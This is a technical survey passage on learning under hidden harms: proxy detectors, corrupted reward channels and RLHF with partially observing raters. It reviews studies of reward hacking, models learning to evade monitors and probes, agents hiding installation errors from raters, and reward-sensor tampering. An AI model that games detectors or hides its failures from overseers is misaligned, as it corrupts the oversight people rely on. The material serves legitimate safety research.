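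In most real systems, the agent also knows something about the case before it acts, such as a file's age and type, which theorists call the *context*. Kirschner and colleagues show that feedback in some contexts can make up for missing feedback in others. Suppose the agent can ask current employees about their files but can't ask people who have left. If the same unknown numbers determine which files matter in both groups, asking current employees also teaches the agent about former employees' files. The guarantee requires the agent to know how often each context occurs. It also depends entirely on the two groups sharing those unknown numbers, and the agent gets no feedback from former employees that could test this assumption.

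Balagopalan and colleagues drop the requirement that everything be linear. A designer can use any prediction model, such as a set of decision trees, to estimate how likely each outcome is in each context, and their algorithms use those predictions to choose actions. For hard games, the algorithm usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally picks one at random. For easy games, it gives each action a probability that falls as its predicted excess loss rises. Both algorithms achieve the usual rates, provided the model can represent the true probabilities, its predictions of the signals improve fast enough, and the game has no borderline or duplicate actions.

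The researchers tested the algorithm for easy games on 12,648 yes-or-no questions, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the weak language model and Llama-2-13B as the strong one. Each call to the strong model counted as a loss of 1, and each wrong answer served counted as a loss of between 1.8 and 3.3. The algorithm had a lower average total loss than an earlier method based on confidence intervals, and the version with decision trees also beat a method designed for apple tasting. The researchers tuned every method with hindsight, so all the results are somewhat optimistic. A simple method that explores first and then commits was also competitive, although its regret grows as *n* to the power 2/3. The researchers attribute its competitive performance to the small number of questions relative to the 138 features describing each question.

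The theory also assumes that the two tables are the same in every context. This doesn't fit many harms well. Deleting a payroll file is worse than deleting a forgotten draft, and the paper notes that a wrong answer matters more for some questions than for others. When severity falls into a few levels, the designer can give each level its own column, so that the tables stay fixed and the context changes only how likely each column is. But checks must then reveal both whether there would have been harm and how serious it would have been, and the designer has to run the test again on the larger tables.

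## Automatic harm detectors and other proxy signals

Checking the shared drive takes up a colleague's time, but software can often record something related to the harm with almost no effort. After each deletion, for example, a program could raise an alarm at any failed attempt to open the missing file. It would miss some harms, because some people who need the file won't try to open it while the program is running. It would also raise some false alarms, because some failed attempts come from old scripts that nobody relies on. The alarm is a *proxy signal*, an observed quantity that is statistically related to the harm but is not the harm itself. Fraud alerts, toxicity scores and human ratings are also proxies.

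### Turning alarms into an estimate of harm

The detector's *detection rate* *d* is the probability of an alarm when a deletion does harm, and its *false-alarm rate* *f* is the probability of an alarm when a deletion does no harm. A detector with *d* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.05 misses 70% of harms, but if the designer knows both rates, it makes an otherwise hopeless game easy.

The agent gives each deletion a score, *x* after an alarm and *y* after silence. It needs scores that average 1 over harmful deletions and 0 over benign ones:

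$$d\,x + (1-d)\,y = 1, \qquad f\,x + (1-f)\,y = 0.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (*d* − *f*)(*x* − *y*) = 1, so an alarm must score 1/(*d* − *f*) more than silence. Substituting this into the second equation gives

$$x = \frac{1-f}{d-f}, \qquad y = \frac{-f}{d-f}.$$

Here *x* is 0.95/0.25 = 3.8 and *y* is −0.05/0.25 = −0.2. An alarm counts for more than one harm because the detector misses most harms, and silence counts for slightly less than zero to cancel the false alarms. If 1,000 deletions set off 100 alarms, the scores add up to 380 − 180 = 200, so the estimate of *p* is 200/1,000 = 0.2. The same correction works for training classifiers on mislabelled data. Natarajan and co-authors published the general formula in 2013, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) restates it.

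The test from the previous section gives the same answer when the signal rows contain probabilities instead of zeros and ones. For deletion, the alarm row is (0.05, 0.3) and the silence row is (0.95, 0.7). Adding 3.5 times the alarm row to −0.5 times the silence row gives (−0.3, 0.7), the difference in loss between deleting and leaving. Deleting is optimal at the tie, so the game is locally observable even without checks. But the agent gets alarms only about files it has deleted, so it learns about the harm partly by causing it.

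The estimate can also be very noisy. The alarm sounds with probability *a* = *f* + (*d* − *f*)*p*, and the two possible scores are 1/(*d* − *f*) apart, so the variance of one score is

$$\frac{a(1-a)}{(d-f)^2}.$$

As the two rates approach each other, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the variance grows without limit. The table shows this for *p* = 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05.

| Source of information | Score for an alarm | Score for silence | Variance | Rounds needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
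|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that never errs | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 84 |
| Detection rate 0.9 | 1.12 | −0.06 | 0.29 | about 120 |
| Detection rate 0.3 | 3.8 | −0.2 | 1.75 | 700 |
| Detection rate 0.1 | 19 | −1 | 24 | about 9,700 |
| Detection rate 0.06 | 95 | −5 | 502 | about 200,000 |

If the rates are equal, the equations have no solution and the game is hopeless again. With a detection rate of 0.06, the game is technically still easy, but the standard error is about 0.22 even after 10,000 deletions. Over that many rounds, an agent would do far better with the roughly 150 checks described earlier.

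### When nobody knows the error rates

Suppose the alarm sounds after 8% of deletions and the false-alarm rate is 0.05, but nobody knows the detection rate. At least two explanations fit:

| Detection rate | Share of harmful rounds *p* | Alarm rate | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.08 | Delete |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.08 | Leave |

A learner cannot tell these two worlds apart from alarms alone, however many it sees. Every algorithm that makes no checks therefore has an average regret of at least 0.11 per round in one of them, by the same arithmetic as for the hopeless game. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) reaches the corresponding conclusion for classifiers trained on labels whose error rates do not depend on the input.

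The designer doesn't always need exact rates. Harmful deletions alone set off alarms in a share *dp* of rounds, so *p* can't be higher than the alarm rate divided by *d*. If the alarm rate is 8%, the designer can show that *p* is below 0.3 with evidence that the detector catches at least 27% of harms, whatever the false-alarm rate. The agent can then delete files without knowing *p* exactly.

The agent also doesn't need to know the rates to rank files by risk, provided that the rates are the same for all files and *d* is above *f*. If deleting spreadsheets sets off more alarms than deleting drafts, people need the spreadsheets more often. An agent that had to free a fixed amount of space could use this ranking to choose between files of equal size, but it would also need to know the level of harm to decide whether to delete anything at all.

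A designer can sometimes estimate the missing rates from the alarms, given another assumption. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates an error rate from the lowest alarm probability found for any input. On the shared drive, the designer would look for a group of files that certainly nobody needs, such as temporary files. Every alarm about those is false, so the alarm rate for that group is the false alarm rate. A group of files that people certainly need would give the detection rate in the same way. The method fails if no such groups exist, or if the detector works better on them than on ordinary files, and alarms alone can't show whether either is the case. An audit of randomly chosen deletions can measure the rates directly. Without some evidence from outside the alarms, a designer can't convert an alarm rate into a harm rate.

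### How learning weakens the link

Even correctly measured rates can become wrong when the agent starts using them. Suppose the drive has two folders of 500 files, and people need 40% of the files in each. The detector catches 55% of harmful deletions in the first folder and 5% in the second. Its false-alarm rate is 5% in both. Someone measures the detection rate across the whole drive and correctly gets 30%.

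If the agent applies that figure to each folder, it estimates *p* at 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second. It therefore leaves the first folder alone and keeps deleting from the second.

| | Deletes from both folders | Deletes only from the second |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmful deletions | 400 | 200 |
| Alarms | 150 | 25 |
| Harm rate estimated from alarms | 0.4 | 0 |
| True harm rate | 0.4 | 0.4 |

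This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about the detector. Training moves the agent towards deletions that set off few alarms, including harmful ones that the detector misses. The designer could prevent the error here by measuring the detection rate in each folder separately. That becomes harder when the agent can choose among many kinds of behaviour, including some that had not occurred when the designer measured the rates.

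*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) summarises two older results on this problem. Skalse and co-authors showed in 2022 that optimising a proxy reward can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. Gao and co-authors found in 2023 that optimising a proxy more strongly first improved true performance and then made it worse. Marklund and colleagues also show that, under the conditions described earlier, an agent whose capability is limited by the right amount produces valuable results.

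### Training language models against detectors

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested how well detectors keep working during training. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems, medical questions and short biographies. Each task had a loophole that allowed *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing what the designers intended. In the coding task, a response that tampered with the tests could earn as much as a correct solution, so the cheating was a silent harm until the researchers added a detector. They ran each experiment ten times with the training data in different orders.

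The detector was either a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) or a *judge* (a larger language model that reads the response). When the detector flagged a response, the penalty equaled the reward for a correct solution. The model still learned to cheat in most of the coding runs.

The researchers also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real ones with equal or higher accuracy. The 3.8 and −0.2 scores are based on the assumption that error rates stay the same whatever the model learns to do, which is true of random errors. Real detectors make more errors on some kinds of response than on others, and training can shift the model towards the kinds they miss.

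The size of the penalty also matters. A successful cheat in the coding task earned 3.5, and an alarm subtracted 3. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. With a 70% detector, cheating would earn 1.4 and honesty 0.65, so the penalty would be too weak. If the errors are random, the designer can correct this by multiplying the scores from the estimator above by 3 and subtracting the result from the reward. On average, cheating then earns 0.5 and honesty 1.55.

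This correction amounts to a heavier penalty. When the detector's errors were not random, heavier penalties suppressed more cheating. But with a penalty proportional to the detector's score and twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

A judge's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to its accuracy during training. Two judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, were right on 86% and 85% of test cases, but models trained against Qwen solved 12.7% of problems afterwards, while those trained against GLM solved 19.4%. In the three runs the researchers examined most closely, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. A second detector may therefore not be an independent check on the first.

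In the biography task, a probe detected 68% of the hacks in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. If its false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, a designer who kept using the 68% detection rate would estimate the harm at about 40% of its true level.

With a stronger judge, a lower alarm threshold and some easier problems, the rate of hacking in the biography task was 86 percentage points lower than without a detector. Penalising flagged responses had an advantage over dropping them from training. When the researchers dropped every response that the true labels marked as cheating, the model still learned to cheat in four of ten coding runs. Dropping responses gives the model no reason to avoid such responses, and similar behaviour that fell just outside the definition of cheating stayed in the training data.

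Another approach is to update the detector as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments that used probes as the only training signal to make models less harmful or more honest. With fixed probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially. In the honesty experiments, updated probes raised the honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New probes fitted after training still recognised harmful and dishonest text about as well as before.

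The updates relied on labelled examples. For harmfulness, the researchers used the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts each time, so the probes could follow changes in how the model represented those texts. But the updates added no information about kinds of harm missing from the examples, which a designer facing a silent harm would need. Lower harmfulness also didn't always mean better answers. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their responses were disrupted text.

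Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the original probe becomes much less reliable if the training algorithm can lower the probe's score by directly adjusting the activations it reads. The probe remains largely reliable if its score is used only as a reward for what the model writes. In a harmfulness task, a fixed probe that read a frozen copy of the original model led to less harm than continuously updated probes at the same level of usefulness.

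These results don't fully agree with those of Wong and colleagues, who used the score only as a penalty on the reward and still saw their detectors deteriorate. The frozen copy may explain part of the difference, since training can't change what it computes for a given text. But training can still change which texts the model writes, so a designer should measure the detector's error rates again after training, on the trained model's own behaviour.

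### The corrupted reward channel

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) introduced a general model of rewards that can't be trusted. An agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, which a *corruption function* computes from the state and the true reward. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The model can also describe a silent harm, as a state whose true reward is low but whose observed reward looks normal.

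Their *no-free-lunch theorem* describes what happens without any restriction on the corruption. Suppose rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the class of possible worlds M allows every true reward function and every corruption function. Let Reg(M, π, s₀, t) be the worst-case regret of a policy π over *t* steps from starting state s₀, measured in true reward against the best policy for each world. Then for every policy, starting state and number of steps,

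$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi,s_0,t)\;\geq\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\check\pi}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\check\pi,s_0,t).$$

In other words, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* but the corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, as on the shared drive without checks. At each step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other.

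The designer has to restrict the corruption to escape the theorem. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most *q* of the others are corrupt. They also make the task easier by letting the agent reach every state, stay wherever it likes and find high true rewards in many places. These assumptions are still not enough for an ordinary learner. They construct tasks with 100 risky states, at most two of them corrupt, in which the average regret approaches 0.99 per step, where the maximum is 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does equally badly under almost any prior beliefs. The state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt, and the agent cannot check that reward from another state because it can observe a state's reward only from within that state.

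Everitt and colleagues' solution is *decoupled feedback*, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, and a short circuit in the shower wouldn't affect the answer. If the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* different states, it can learn every true reward in a finite expected time, and its average regret then falls towards zero. In the second case, at most *q* of the observations are wrong, so the majority must be right.

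Suppose the alarm program keeps its logs on the shared drive, and deleting certain files stops it from working. If five separate machines monitor each deletion and a deletion can disable at most two, the majority report is still correct. But this works only if the errors depend on where the observation takes place. If all five machines use the same software and none can recognise a harm to former employees, all five will report that nothing is wrong. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, accuracy dropped for all four judges, which suggests that detectors can share weaknesses in practice.

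Everitt and colleagues also studied what an agent can do without decoupled feedback. One option, *quantilisation*, is to choose at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always choosing the state with the highest. This keeps the average regret to about 0.06 per step if high true rewards are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, but the designer needs outside evidence that corruption is that rare.

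### What researchers have built on the model

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupling into a practical training method. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. The method assumes that tampering adds the same amount to a rating whichever action the agent asked about.

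Suppose the supervisor would rate deleting a file 0.4 and leaving it 0.7, but deleting it also causes a fault that adds 1 to the rating the agent receives. An ordinary agent receives 1.4 for deleting and 0.7 for leaving, so it learns to delete. If an agent trained with decoupled approval deletes half the time, the fault adds 0.5 on average to both ratings. It receives an average of 0.9 for deleting and 1.2 for leaving, which preserves the original difference of 0.3. Uesato and colleagues prove that when tampering raises all ratings equally on average, the average update is the same as it would be without tampering. In their simulated 3D environments, standard agents learned to tamper and decoupled agents did not.

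The guarantee doesn't cover a fault that replaces every rating with the same number, because the ratings then contain no information. It also doesn't help if the supervisor doesn't know that deleting the file is harmful, because even the honest rating is wrong in that case.

Other researchers assume a limit on how often corruption occurs rather than where. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a standard reinforcement learning algorithm when a fraction ε of the observed rewards is corrupt. It proves that some error is unavoidable by constructing two tasks whose observed rewards are indistinguishable but whose correct value estimates differ by an amount proportional to the square root of ε and to the noise in the rewards. If the uncorrupted rewards have no noise, the learner can recover the usual guarantees. This assumption fits occasional faults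 better than a silent harm, which can make the feedback wrong every time the agent takes a particular action.

Later work on approval also has to deal with supervisors that are themselves learned models. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines MONA, a method that trains an agent to look only a short way ahead and uses an overseer's approval to account for long-term consequences. The agent acts in a small grid world where it can block a camera and score twice for the same task. In the reference results, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases. MONA with exact approval eliminated the cheating and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

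Heath then replaced exact approval with classifiers trained to predict intended and cheating behaviour. The best version showed no cheating either, but produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate mainly to too little training, since that run had 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to discover the cheat, so it isn't yet clear whether learned approval would prevent cheating under full training.

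## Human raters who see only part of what happened

Many errors in human ratings occur because raters judge what they believe happened. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the hand was sometimes only in front of the ball, but the evaluators gave it positive feedback because they thought it had grasped the ball.

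That experiment used an early form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), now a standard way to train language models. People compare two responses, or two action sequences, and choose the one they prefer. Designers fit a *reward model* to these choices, so that it gives higher scores to the kinds of behaviour people chose. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the system to earn high scores.

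The usual theory gives every possible history *s* a *return* G(*s*), the total reward for everything that happened in it. The rater prefers history *s* to history *s′* with probability

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))}},$$

where β measures how consistently the rater picks the better one. If β is 1 and the returns differ by 2, the rater picks the better history 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, a designer can work backwards from these percentages to the difference in return between any two histories. Training needs nothing more, because adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which behaviour is best.

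Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop the assumption that the rater sees the whole history. Their rater sees an observation *o*, such as a log file, and has a belief B(*s* | *o*) about how likely each history is, given that observation. The rater then compares observations by their average return under that belief:

$$(BG)(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s).$$

The agent sees everything. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything too, so it trains the agent to produce histories that look good to the rater.

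Suppose a rater compares logs of what the agent did with each file on the shared drive. The logs show whether a file was deleted, but not whether anybody needed it. A rater who thinks people needed 10% of the deleted files values deleting a file at −0.1 and leaving it at −0.3, and so prefers deletion. The rater would make the same choices even if people had actually needed half of the deleted files. More comparisons would only measure the rater's belief more precisely.

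### An installation that fails quietly

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can run the installation with a setting that discards error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further 1, because the user would want to know about it. The rater sees only the log, which shows successes whether or not error messages are discarded.

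If the log mentions only the drivers, there are two explanations. The agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. A log with a visible failure has a return of −4, so it looks worse. If CUDA installations succeed half the time, the averages are:

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average return | How it looks to the rater |
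|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. The rater already suspects that half of all drivers-only logs conceal a failure, but the agent gains by hiding errors as long as the rater's estimate is below 5/6. Once the agent always attempts CUDA and hides failures, every drivers-only log conceals one, and a rater who still thinks the chance is one half will overrate all of them. Lang and colleagues show that this overrating disappears if the rater knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic.

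A more suspicious rater creates a different problem. Suppose CUDA installations succeed only 10% of the time. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, because attempting the CUDA installation with errors showing is worth −2.5 on average. But if the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that a failure was hidden from a drivers-only log, the rater will value stopping at −4.4. The agent then learns to attempt the installation with errors showing, because that gets a better average rating than stopping.

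### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* of a history as how much better it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. The *underestimation error* is how much worse it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look worse. For a policy π, let J(π) be its true average return, J_obs(π) its average return as it looks to the rater, and E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) its average overestimation and underestimation errors.

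Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, and *overjustification* if its E⁻ and J are both lower. The agent that hides errors shows deceptive inflation, raising E⁺ from 0 to 1.5. The agent that attempts a hopeless installation to avoid suspicion is overjustifying. A doctoral student also overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

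Their theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. Take a truly best policy that isn't the best-looking one, and a best-looking policy that isn't truly best. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the identity

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi).$$

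The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is called overjustification.

The word "deceptive" here doesn't imply any intention. The theorem doesn't show that the loss is large or that a real training run would find the best-looking policy. In the example, hiding errors causes a loss of only 0.5, although a larger penalty for hidden failures would increase it. As evidence that such behaviour occurs in practice, Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and co-authors, in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into thinking the models had done better on questions and programming tasks than they had.

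Both failures can occur together. In another example, the agent installs Python, which is worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy adds 5 if it succeeds and subtracts 1 if it fails. A successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which subtracts 1 because the user doesn't want to read it. Installations succeed half the time, so the best choice is to try without detailed logging, for an average return of 3. If the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that silence means success, they value skipping NumPy at 5.5 when it is worth 1, and the agent learns to skip it. If the rater thinks the chance is only 10%, the agent learns to use detailed logging and earns 2.5.

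### Which values the comparisons determine

Suppose the designer knows exactly what the rater believes after each observation. The comparisons then reveal (BG)(*o*) for every observation, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that two return functions produce the same choices exactly when they differ by a constant plus an element of

$$\ker B \,\cap\, \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

Here ker B is the set of changes to the returns that average to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater observes, and im Γ is the set of return functions produced by adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of these two sets the *ambiguity*. If the ambiguity contains only zero, unlimited comparisons determine every return up to a constant. Otherwise, some differences in value remain unknown.

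On the shared drive, suppose the rater thinks that people needed 20% of the deleted files. Two different sets of values then lead to the same choices:

| | Deleted, not needed | Deleted, needed | Left alone | How a deletion looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only losing needed files matters | 0 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Every deletion is a small nuisance | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

If the agent can tell which files people need, it should leave those alone under the first set of values and delete everything under the second. No number of comparisons between these logs can show which set is right.

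As in the observability test, we need to check whether the signals can produce the needed difference. In that test, the learner knew the losses and had to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Here the learner doesn't know the values, and each observation supplies a row of belief probabilities. With the three histories in the order of the table, a deletion gives the row (0.8, 0.2, 0) and a file left alone gives (0, 0, 1). The difference between deleting a needed file and leaving a file alone is (0, 1, −1). No weighted sum of the two rows equals this difference, because the first entry of every such sum is four times the second. If the designer also gives the rater a log showing that somebody needed the deleted file, that adds the row (0, 1, 0), and subtracting (0, 0, 1) from it gives the difference.

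The observability test needs only the differences between neighbouring actions, whereas an ambiguity of zero determines the value of every history. Some ambiguity may therefore be harmless, because it concerns values that never affect which policy is best.

Comparisons also can't replace information about how often a harm occurs. The designer can learn from them how bad people think it is to lose a needed file, but not how many of the deleted files people needed. Lang and colleagues' agent sees the full state, so it can supply the missing facts itself. The agent on the shared drive can't, so even with perfectly learned values it would still need checks or some other signal to estimate *p*.

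Because returns are sums of rewards, unambiguous logs can help resolve ambiguous ones. In the NumPy example, the rater can't distinguish stopping after Python from a quiet NumPy installation, but other logs are unambiguous. Doing nothing has a return of 0, failing to install NumPy without Python has a return of −1, and failing after installing Python has a return of 0. Installing Python must therefore add 1, so stopping after Python has a return of 1. If the rater believes there is a 10% chance that the silent log came from a successful NumPy installation, and values that log at 1.5, then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *x* = 1.5, so a quiet installation has a return of 6.

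The CUDA example remains ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so the raters' comparisons determine only an average of the two returns. A reward function can fit the feedback perfectly while giving an extremely high value to successes where the agent discarded error messages and a correspondingly low value to other successes, and an agent trained on it will hide errors.

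### Correcting for what the rater believes

Lang and colleagues tested both forms of training with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. They fitted reward models to the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct histories, then computed the best policy for each model. They repeated each case ten times and got the same learned policy every time.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that accounts for the belief | Truly best |
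|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | hides errors | hides errors | shows errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | attempts CUDA openly | stops | stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | skips NumPy | installs quietly | installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | uses detailed logging | installs quietly | installs quietly |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and accounting for the rater's beliefs fixed three. The fourth still failed because of the ambiguity in the CUDA task. The other CUDA case has the same kind of ambiguity, and the researchers attribute its success to luck. They also constructed an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does, so a designer who knows the rater's beliefs but ignores the remaining ambiguity can do worse than with ordinary RLHF.

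Errors in the assumed beliefs matter too. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but what counts as small depends on the task. In the last NumPy case, suppose the designer thinks the rater is 20% sure that silence means success, when the true figure is 10%. The designer then infers a return of 3.5 instead of 6, by solving 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × *x* = 1.5. A quiet attempt now seems to average 1.75, which is less than the 2.5 from detailed logging, so the agent goes back to overjustifying. The error is large because the correction divides by the small probability that the rater gives to success, just as correcting for a weak detector divides by the small gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

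It is hard to find out what real raters believe. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets typically contain prompts, responses and choices, but usually don't directly measure the rater's state or what the rater saw earlier. Raters' beliefs can also change their choices when what they observe stays the same. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study that shifted people's preferences by priming them with different ideas about what an agent could do. A rater who overestimates the agent may prefer the start of a risky path that only a flawless agent could finish safely, and training on that preference can produce a worse policy.

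A complicated task has too many possible histories for anyone to write down the probability a person assigns to each. Lang and Forré describe histories by *features*, such as "grasped the ball", and assume that a history's return is a weighted sum of the strengths of its features. They apply the rater's feedback to the features the rater believes are present. Praise for the hovering robot hand then counts as evidence that people value grasping, rather than as a reward for hovering.

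The same idea resolves the ambiguity about deleted files if the rater's beliefs vary enough. Suppose the rater thinks people need 10% of drafts and 50% of spreadsheets. The rater values deleting a draft at 0.2 and deleting a spreadsheet at −0.2, relative to leaving the file alone. The believed chance of harm is 40 percentage points higher for the spreadsheet and the value is 0.4 lower, so the rater puts the harm at 1 and the benefit of freeing space at 0.3. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the feedback determines all returns in this way. This holds, for example, when the believed feature combinations span all those that can occur.

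They also show that a complete model is enough if it *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. The model doesn't need to match the rater's own concepts. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already encode many human concepts. This preliminary proposal includes no experiments, and a designer would still need evidence that a particular model covers the rater's beliefs.

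### Assistants that choose what people see

Hiding errors increases the agent's reward in these examples because the reward is the rating. By contrast, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI assistant share one reward function. Only the person knows this function, so the assistant has to learn it from the person's behaviour.

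In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment averages −0.5, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5, so the best assistant reveals its errors.

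Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes* with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person strictly more information. They prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere, but one that knows more than the person sometimes needs to. Suppose a person lists the available versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software on the machine. If the assistant can't send messages, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If it could send messages without limit or penalty, it could explain which versions are compatible instead, but real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

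Even a well-meaning assistant can have other reasons to interfere. It might disguise one choice as another to learn preferences that the person's ordinary choices wouldn't reveal. It might also simplify information for someone who makes mistakes. In the researchers' example, a person chooses between two command options, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual shows the exact values, while a short summary shows only which option is better. If the person chooses according to the formula for raters with β = 1, the average value is about 3.93 with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual, because the person makes more mistakes when the difference looks small.

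They also simulated a choice among five products, in which the assistant could hide products from the person. When the assistant knew nothing that the person didn't, hiding products only lowered the payoff. When the person chose almost at random, the best strategy was to hide four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for the person. So a designer can't treat every missing piece of information as evidence of bad intent. These results describe the best possible assistants but don't show how to train one, and finding the best pair of strategies is computationally infeasible in general. An assistant trained on ratings has the incentives in Lang and colleagues' examples, whatever goals its designers intended.

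### Learning a safety limit from comparisons

A safety limit requires more information from raters than a ranking. Li and colleagues infer safety costs from people's comparisons and safety labels. They point out that the formula used to model raters' choices is good at identifying which behaviour has the higher safety cost, but poor at estimating how much higher it is.

Suppose nine runs of a robot each have a safety cost of 1 and a tenth has a cost of 50, because one collision led to several others. The average is 5.9. A model that assigns the tenth run 5 instead of 50 predicts almost the same choices, since with β = 1 the rater would prefer any of the other runs to it 98% of the time instead of practically always. But the average would then be 1.4, so the robot would wrongly seem to meet an average limit of 3. Li and colleagues argue that this error is common because true safety costs often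 include a few very large values, while the standard model tends to infer a more symmetric distribution.

Their remedy is a *dead zone*. The standard method pushes the estimated cost of a run labelled unsafe above the limit, while theirs pushes it above the limit plus a margin. They prove that this raises the estimated costs of unsafe runs, but not that the resulting costs are the right size, which depends on the margin. The dead zone also has no effect on a run that raters label safe because they can't see the harm.

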